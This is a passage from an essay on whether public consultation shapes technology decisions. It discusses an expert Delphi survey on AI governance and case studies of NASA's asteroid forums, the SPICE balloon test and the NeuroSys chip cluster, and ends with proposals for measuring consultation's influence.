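| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| The EU's rules will hinder innovation and drive companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 19% | 5% |

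The researchers asked participants both what they expected and what they wanted. From the expectations alone, a reader might have concluded that Europe's experts were content to let regulation fall behind. The answers about what they wanted would not have shown that few of them thought global governance would arrive in time. The two ratings separate expectations from values, as the columns for chance and cost separated those two things for Ana, Ben and Cho, but they have no common unit and so cannot be combined into a score.

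Participants also thought it highly desirable, but considerably less likely, that the EU would set up citizen panels or similar bodies for AI. But they ranked citizen participation last among priorities for AI governance, behind such things as transparency and the safety testing of advanced models. Several still praised it in their written comments, and one explained that governments first needed procedures for taking in citizens' views. Asking people what they find desirable therefore cannot replace asking them about their priorities, because they can sincerely want something and still rank it last.

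Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two ratings a desirability-probability gap. A council could misuse this gap by treating it as a guide to what is worth attempting. Whether the EU creates citizen panels depends largely on officials and legislators, and five of the 22 people who answered the first round worked for EU institutions. If people in their position decide not to try to create the panels because success looks unlikely, they help make the forecast come true.

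The panel was small and had no lay members, so its answers show what some experts, not citizens, think of citizen participation. The researchers had invited 203 people. With 22 answers, one person changing their mind moves a result by about 4.5 percentage points. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which may partly explain why so few thought that regulation would drive companies away. Only 12 people answered both rounds, and the researchers did not show them the full first-round results. The study therefore cannot show whether the experts would have revised their views after reading one another's reasons, and finding that out is usually the main reason to run a Delphi study.

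Probability ratings at least make forecasts checkable. At the end of the decade, it will be fairly clear whether robust global governance of AI exists. A story about a journalist who loses his job to a chatbot is much harder to check, because that will happen to some journalists and not others, and the writer did not say how many. None of the scenario-writing studies tested its stories against events. But a story can be valuable even if its plot never happens, provided it draws attention to a danger early enough for someone to prevent it.

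In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues proposed a second stage in which other people would rate the stories for likelihood, severity and desirability. A council considering care robots could similarly collect stories from users, relatives and care workers, list every effect they describe, and then ask a random sample of residents how likely they think each effect is and how much of one benefit they would give up to avoid it. The answers about what residents would give up would come close to a representative picture of their values, but their estimates of likelihood would still be a poor substitute for a trial.

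## Whether consultation changes what is built

Even if a council collected vivid stories, careful forecasts and honest priorities about care robots, it could still buy the robot it had already planned to buy. Critics of participation think this is the usual outcome, and their argument doesn't assume bad faith. The sponsor of a consultation usually has a plan before it begins. Its staff ask about decisions they still have to make, such as whether the robot should cook, and leave out those they consider settled, such as whether to buy robots at all. They invite people interested enough in the subject to give up a Saturday for it. Afterwards they adopt the suggestions that fit the plan and set aside the rest.

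If the critics are right, a consultation that changes nothing is worse than no consultation, because the council can then say that it asked the public, which makes its plan for the robots harder to oppose.

### Why critics expect consultation to confirm existing plans

In a 2008 article, Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy at the University of Sussex, argued that the kind of answer an assessment gives matters at least as much as who takes part in it. An assessment closes down a choice if it ends in a single recommendation. It opens up the choice if it shows how the best option depends on assumptions and values. Both experts and citizens can do either. An economist can open up a choice by reporting how the result changes when family visits count for more, and a citizens' panel can close it down if the facilitator needs everyone to agree by the end of the session. Adding citizens therefore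 doesn't widen a council's options by itself. Officials who will have to defend a decision also usually prefer a single answer.

Someone does eventually have to choose. In *Anticipatory alignment work*, Smolka, Neudert and colleagues quote Stirling's response that power, and the ways it closes down options, "may confidently be expected to take care of themselves". On this view, scholars should focus on widening the options. This is sensible advice for scholars, but it gives residents no assurance that the final choice will reflect the wider range.

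In 2014, Michiel van Oudheusden objected that advocates of responsible innovation treat deliberation largely as an exchange of reasons and neglect the politics in it and around it. Participants bargain, form alliances and decide which remarks count as reasonable. A workshop that gives everyone the same speaking time is still unequal if an engineer can end a discussion by calling an idea unrealistic. The decision to hold a deliberation is also political, because it gives some people authority over a policy at the expense of others.

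Maarten Hajer and Jeroen Oomen make a more general criticism in their 2025 book *Captured Futures*. As Smolka and colleagues summarise it, some people promote the future they want by lobbying or deliberately spreading doubt, while subtler and possibly unintentional practices make one future seem inevitable and others implausible or even unthinkable. Hajer and Oomen call anticipation "captured" when the futures people discuss closely resemble the past and present. This can happen when technology assessors mostly study the visions of a small elite, as Sand complains they do. Even a friendly consultation could be captured in this sense if it let residents choose between three robots but gave them no way to ask for more carers.

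The charge of capture may be too hard to disprove. If a consultation confirms the plan, critics can call it captured, and if it changes a detail, they can call the change too small to matter. Engineers and citizens may also agree on a design because it is better. The stricter test of responsiveness is fairer to both sides. If different values among the participants would have led to a different technology, the critics are wrong about that case.

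Three well-documented cases allow a rough version of this test. In each, some questions were still open and the sponsors had already settled others.

| | Still open | Already settled |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid forums | How to collect material from an asteroid | That NASA would pursue the mission |
| SPICE | Whether and when to fly a test balloon | That researchers would study climate engineering |
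| NeuroSys | How members described their goals | That they would develop brain-inspired chips |

### NASA's choice between an asteroid and a boulder

In 2014 NASA was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would bring all or part of an asteroid into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit. NASA was considering two designs. Option A would catch a whole asteroid about 10 metres across in an inflatable bag. Option B would land on an asteroid about ten times as wide and use robotic arms to pick up a boulder 1 to 3 metres across. ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups, put the choice to members of the public at day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston that November. Guston was the ECAST project's principal investigator.

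*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98 people attended in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. The organisers tried to match the population of each state and limited the number of space professionals and enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. Participants watched a video about the two designs, discussed them in groups of six to eight, and voted.

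| | Option A: whole asteroid | Option B: boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (86 votes) | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| Phoenix (93 votes) | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| Both (179 votes) | 24% | 76% |

NASA chose the boulder in March 2015. An advocate of participation could easily present this as citizens choosing the design of a space mission.

But the citizens had little room to choose. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) is an account of the project by two of its organisers, Mahmud Farooque from ECAST and Jason Kessler from NASA. They recall that ECAST's first, broad questions alarmed NASA's programme leads, who took them as a challenge to the whole mission. Scientists were already divided over its merits. Kessler's team decided to ask how to capture an asteroid, but not why. At two of the 27 tables in the forums, people could not agree on either design because they thought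 private industry should do the exploring, a view for which the ballot had no box.

Cowing (2015) objected in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* that participants seemed to have seen only NASA's material about a mission that Congress and many planetary scientists doubted. The briefing also described the boulder option as more useful for planetary defence, because the boulder's mass would strengthen the gravitational pull of a spacecraft used to tow a dangerous asteroid off course. Participants ranked planetary defence among the mission's three most important goals, so the briefing probably influenced their vote, though that is not a fault if the engineering claim was correct.

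A bigger problem is that participants were told the two designs would cost essentially the same. A month later, SpaceNews reports, NASA was weighing whether the boulder option's additional technologies were worth about $100 million more. Participants therefore never considered one of the main trade-offs in the decision.

ECAST gave NASA an interim report of the results at the start of December 2014, in time for the decision, which NASA had planned to make that month but postponed until March. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says in Farooque and Kessler's account that he would not call the public's support the deciding factor, but it may have "pushed it over the threshold". Kessler says that the results were not part of the final decision criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Both men were recalling events from eight years earlier, and Kessler had championed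 the forums.

NASA's public reasons were mostly technical. *NASA Chooses Plucky Option B for Asteroid Redirect Mission* reports that a large asteroid would offer many boulders to choose from, that the spacecraft could test its gravitational pull on the asteroid, and that the technology would be more useful for reaching Mars. Companies and other organisations had also shown more interest in the boulder option. The forums are not among these reasons, and there were rumours that NASA had already settled on the boulder in December. Scientific American's *NASA Chooses a Boulder as the Next Destination for Its Astronauts* attributes the choice to operational flexibility. Few asteroids were suitable for the inflatable bag, and that would still have been true if 76 per cent of participants had voted for it.

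A match between a vote and a decision can be weak evidence of influence. Suppose NASA had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the boulder, the option the vote favoured, on technical grounds alone, and an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that NASA would simply follow the vote. A match was certain if NASA was following the vote and 80 per cent likely if it was not. Seeing the match should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to about 12 per cent, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12.

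Cowing went further and claimed that NASA had made its decisions well before the forums, though he later added that some early results had apparently reached the agency before it chose. He was right that NASA had committed to the mission without asking the public, but probably wrong about the design, which NASA was still studying even if it was leaning towards the boulder option.

Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* is much more favorable to the project but concedes that NASA could have chosen the boulder on technical merits alone. It argues that the forums let NASA claim that the choice was also "socially robust", meaning it responded to values the public shared. A critic would reply that NASA was using the public's authority to justify a decision its engineers would have made anyway.

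Despite that authority, a budget proposal for 2018 on NASA's website cancelled the mission to accommodate rising development costs elsewhere in human spaceflight. *NASA Closing Out Asteroid Redirect Mission* reports that managers received notice in April 2017 that funding would end, and that the mission also lacked support in Congress. NASA said it would continue developing the solar electric propulsion system. Both designs would have used that system, so the citizens' vote had no bearing on the part of the mission that survived.

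Taming Complexity's *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* argues that NASA added the forums to a process whose purpose a 2012 study had already set. That study, which proposed capturing an asteroid partly as a first step towards mining asteroids, is a good example of an agenda that predates consultation. The article is less convincing when it claims that NASA ignored the participants' priorities, on the grounds that the boulder option would teach nothing about planetary defence. Both the forum briefing and NASA's announcement said that the option would help with this.

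Interviews with five NASA staff and seven ECAST members, reported in *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* (Torres and Fowler, 2022), help explain why the organisers had so little freedom. Supporters inside NASA approached senior managers one at a time and left the most likely opponents until last. They also announced the project quietly to avoid alarming the communications office. Some colleagues feared that the public might ask for something quite different from plans that the White House and Congress had "politically blessed".

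This supports the critics' account of how consultations come to avoid large questions. But a president and a legislature have a better democratic claim than 186 people in two cities to decide whether to fly a mission. The critics' complaint would be stronger if NASA had been protecting a plan that no elected body had approved.

### SPICE and the balloon that never flew

SPICE, the British climate-engineering project that helped shape the framework of responsible innovation, is a harder case for the critics because its researchers dropped a planned test. They wanted to know whether a balloon on a long hose could one day release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. As a first step, they planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose over a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray a small amount of water.

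The test could not have affected the climate and would probably have passed an ordinary safety review, but Britain's research councils made it conditional on the stage-gate review. In June 2011 a panel that included natural and social scientists judged the plans against five criteria, which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe in their account of the framework.

| What the team had to show | The panel's view |
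|---|---|
| The test was safe and the team had managed its main risks | Satisfied |
| The test complied with regulations | Satisfied |
| The team had explained the project clearly enough for a balanced discussion | More work needed |
| The team had described possible future uses and effects and would keep reviewing them | More work needed |
| The team had ways to learn what the public and stakeholders thought | More work needed |

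An ordinary review would have stopped after the first two criteria. The other three required the engineers to address the purpose of the research and other people's views of it. The funders postponed the test that autumn. Campaign groups were also demanding that the funders cancel it, because they saw even a harmless test as a step towards deployment.

Researchers led by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon held workshops in which members of the public discussed the planned test. Nearly all the participants were willing to let it go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. They distinguished between researching a technology and using it, while the campaigners feared that research would lead to use.

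The team cancelled the test in May 2012 for several reasons. Two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related technology before it began, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Governments had also not agreed on rules for outdoor climate engineering experiments. Work on particles and climate models continued.

The stage-gate review probably contributed to the cancellation. If the panel had asked only about safety, the balloon might well have flown in the autumn of 2011, before the patent became a reason to stop. The public workshops did not cause the cancellation, since most participants would have allowed the test. The patent and the lack of rules would still have been problems if participants had been more enthusiastic. The review therefore changed what the researchers built, but the participants' values did not steer the result. The campaigners came closer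 to getting what they wanted, although nobody had invited them to take part in the decision.

It's also debatable whether the cancellation was a good result. Someone who fears a slide towards solar geoengineering will welcome it, but a follower of Collingridge might regret it, because spraying water from a hose over an airfield is about as cheap and reversible as a trial can be. Much of what people know about the review comes from Owen, who helped to design it, and Macnaghten, who chaired the panel. They had reason to think well of it, though they do not hide the patent problem.

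### NeuroSys and the return of the chip factory

NeuroSys is a publicly funded research cluster around Aachen, in western Germany. Its members develop neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain and may run AI programs on much less energy. The founders promised greener AI, less European dependence on American and Chinese technology, and new jobs in a region that is phasing out lignite mining. They expected the work to lead to a chip factory there.

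In a study published online in December 2025, Smolka and colleagues describe their attempt to widen this vision. Three of them worked inside the cluster as social scientists. The team interviewed 29 people about what they wanted NeuroSys to achieve, then brought 18 together at a workshop to turn the answers into stories about desirable futures. The team used this material to write four scenarios, which 40 members discussed at a second workshop.

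| Scenario | Set in | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 2050 | Companies build a €10 billion plant on the site of a former open-pit mine |
| Research centre | 2040 | Physicists, neuroscientists, philosophers and others do basic research together |
| Innovation platform | 2047 | Firms and universities develop prototypes and train engineers |
| Public agency | 2034 | Plays, exhibitions and workshops let people debate the effects of new computing |

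Members had more doubts about the official vision than their public presentations suggested. Some pointed out that efficient chips might not save energy if people responded by using more AI. Others doubted that former miners would find work in a factory that needs highly skilled staff. A lead engineer said that the factory was desirable but not the only goal, and that growth in the cluster's smaller companies would also count as success.

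The cluster then applied for a second round of funding. In a presentation to the funder, it said "we stick to the idea" of building a factory in the region. When the funder asked about the other three scenarios, which had been alternatives to this plan, members answered that the cluster could pursue them in parallel and that they would lead up to the factory. Summaries of all four scenarios stayed in the application.

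Of the three cases, this one supports the critics most clearly. The members gave up the alternatives themselves, apparently without being ordered to, in front of the people who could fund their next three years of work. In private, many continued to treat the cluster as a source of support for their own projects, some of which had little to do with a factory. A variety of goals therefore survived, but mostly where the public could not see or influence them.

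Apart from two interested people from the region, the organisers had recruited only from inside the cluster. They did this to build trust in an already mixed group, and they acknowledge that it limited the futures people imagined. Ideas such as using less computing, resisting AI, or letting local communities direct the region's economic change came up only rarely, in informal conversations. The case therefore shows that mild alternatives from insiders gave way to the original vision, but not what would happen if residents with different values tried to change the plan.

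More radical ideas from outsiders could plausibly fare even worse, but residents can put pressure on a project in ways that employees cannot. One coordinator wanted civil society to "be taken along" partly because activists might otherwise protest against the factory. He mainly wanted to secure their acceptance, but his concern also implies that they could cause trouble.

The members also had no power to build a factory. They needed an established chipmaker to invest, and that chipmaker would want customers and government subsidies. One economist predicted that large companies would queue up once the hardware existed, and that the sums involved would then grow from about €8 million to at least €8 billion. Other members thought that the established chipmakers would decide, and that these companies planned more than ten years ahead. In 2025, Intel cancelled plans for a chip factory in Magdeburg,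 another German city, despite the prospect of large federal subsidies. Even if NeuroSys had formally abandoned its factory, that might not have changed what anyone built in the region.

Members did control their own research, but the workshops produced little commitment there. When the organisers asked people what they would personally do to bring a scenario about, one participant noticed that nobody said "I'll do it!" A company representative compared sustainability to sport, which people know is good for them but keep putting off. The second round of funding was to include work on a circular economy for chips, in which manufacturers reuse materials and parts. This work could eventually change a design, but it cannot be attributed to the scenario exercise alone, because members had also raised environmental concerns at several other meetings.

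### Reflection and learning as effects

Defenders of participation reply that changing the product is only one possible effect. An engineer who begins to question the purpose of a project may choose a different one next time, and an official who learns what people care about may use that knowledge years later. Smolka and colleagues say that they moved members of NeuroSys from one dominant vision of the future towards several, including futures with citizen participation and closer attention to the whole life of a chip. Surveys before and after the forums in Phoenix and Boston indicated that participants had learned a great deal about asteroids and become more interested in them.

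Officials may have learned something too. Johnson says the forums were the only time in 40 years of government service that he had talked directly with the public about his work. He was struck by how important participants thought planetary defence was and how disappointed they were that NASA was not doing more. But he thought NASA already knew what the public would say about the choice between the two designs.

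Some defenders also think the effects accumulate. A reply to Farooque and Kessler in *Boundary-Pushing Citizen Engagement* (Issues in Science and Technology) argues that such exercises build up the "interstitial tissue" for more continuous engagement between agencies and the public. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reflexive method for planning these exercises, intended to give the public a larger part in decisions. An early forum might then be worth holding even if it did not change what was built, because the staff who ran it would know how to run a better one.

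This reply is fair in principle. A council that consults residents about robots, buys the model it already wanted, and uses what it learned to improve its home-care service has not wasted its money. But learning is easy to claim, because people learn something from almost any well-run event, and a survey that evening cannot show whether they will act on it. In NeuroSys, members already held different visions when the researchers interviewed them, so the workshops may have recorded those differences more than they created them. A manufacturer that discovers which phrases calm people who object to its robot has also learned from consultation, but this is not the kind of learning defenders have in mind.

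The claim about accumulation has little support so far. NASA never held another exercise of this kind. Farooque says that other federal agencies have paid for much larger ones but have not used them to inform decisions about their programmes. Kessler blames the lack of a permanent office responsible for such work. He may be right, since the asteroid forums depended on a few enthusiasts with a budget and the support of their superiors. If so, the lessons of a forum tend to be lost when those enthusiasts leave, unless the agency gives someone the job of using them.

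### Evidence that would show an effect

The easiest improvement would be for decision-makers to write down what they would choose, and why, before they see the results of a consultation. If NASA's managers had ranked the two designs in October 2014 and again in December, outsiders could have seen whether anyone changed their mind. The managers could also have said in advance what they would do if the public preferred the inflatable bag. If a sponsor cannot name any result that would change its plan, it should tell participants so before asking them to take part.

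Learning should also show up in choices that involve some sacrifice. An engineer might give up a feature, a funder might move money, or organisers might ask a question in a later consultation that they avoided in the first. People other than the organisers should look for these changes, and wait a few years before deciding that none occurred. In NeuroSys, they could check whether the circular-economy work alters an actual chip and whether anyone traces the change to the scenarios. Smolka and colleagues hope to hold discussions with a wider public and bring the resulting futures back to the cluster. If a later plan dropped or redesigned the factory because of those discussions, that would be a clear counterexample to the critics' view.

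Interviews would help to establish causes but would not be enough, because people who enjoyed a project tend to remember it as influential. A detailed timeline would also help. In the case of SPICE, the order of the panel's judgement, the postponement, the patent dispute and the cancellation makes some explanations more plausible than others. The timeline should also record requests that sponsors refused, since a list of changes alone would make almost any consultation look productive.

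The best evidence would come from comparing many similar projects. A funder could choose at random which of its projects consult stakeholders, then ask engineers to count the important design changes in each project without telling them which projects consulted stakeholders. Random choice matters because teams that volunteer to consult people may already be more willing to change their designs. To find out whether stakeholders influenced the changes, the engineers would also have to compare the changes with the stakeholders' requests.

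Such a study would have to be large. Suppose consultation raises the share of projects that make an important change from 10 to 30 per cent. With 20 projects in each group, the funder might see important changes in six projects that consulted people and two that did not. If consultation had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. With 100 projects in each group, a difference of 30 to 10 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but few funders have 200 comparable projects.
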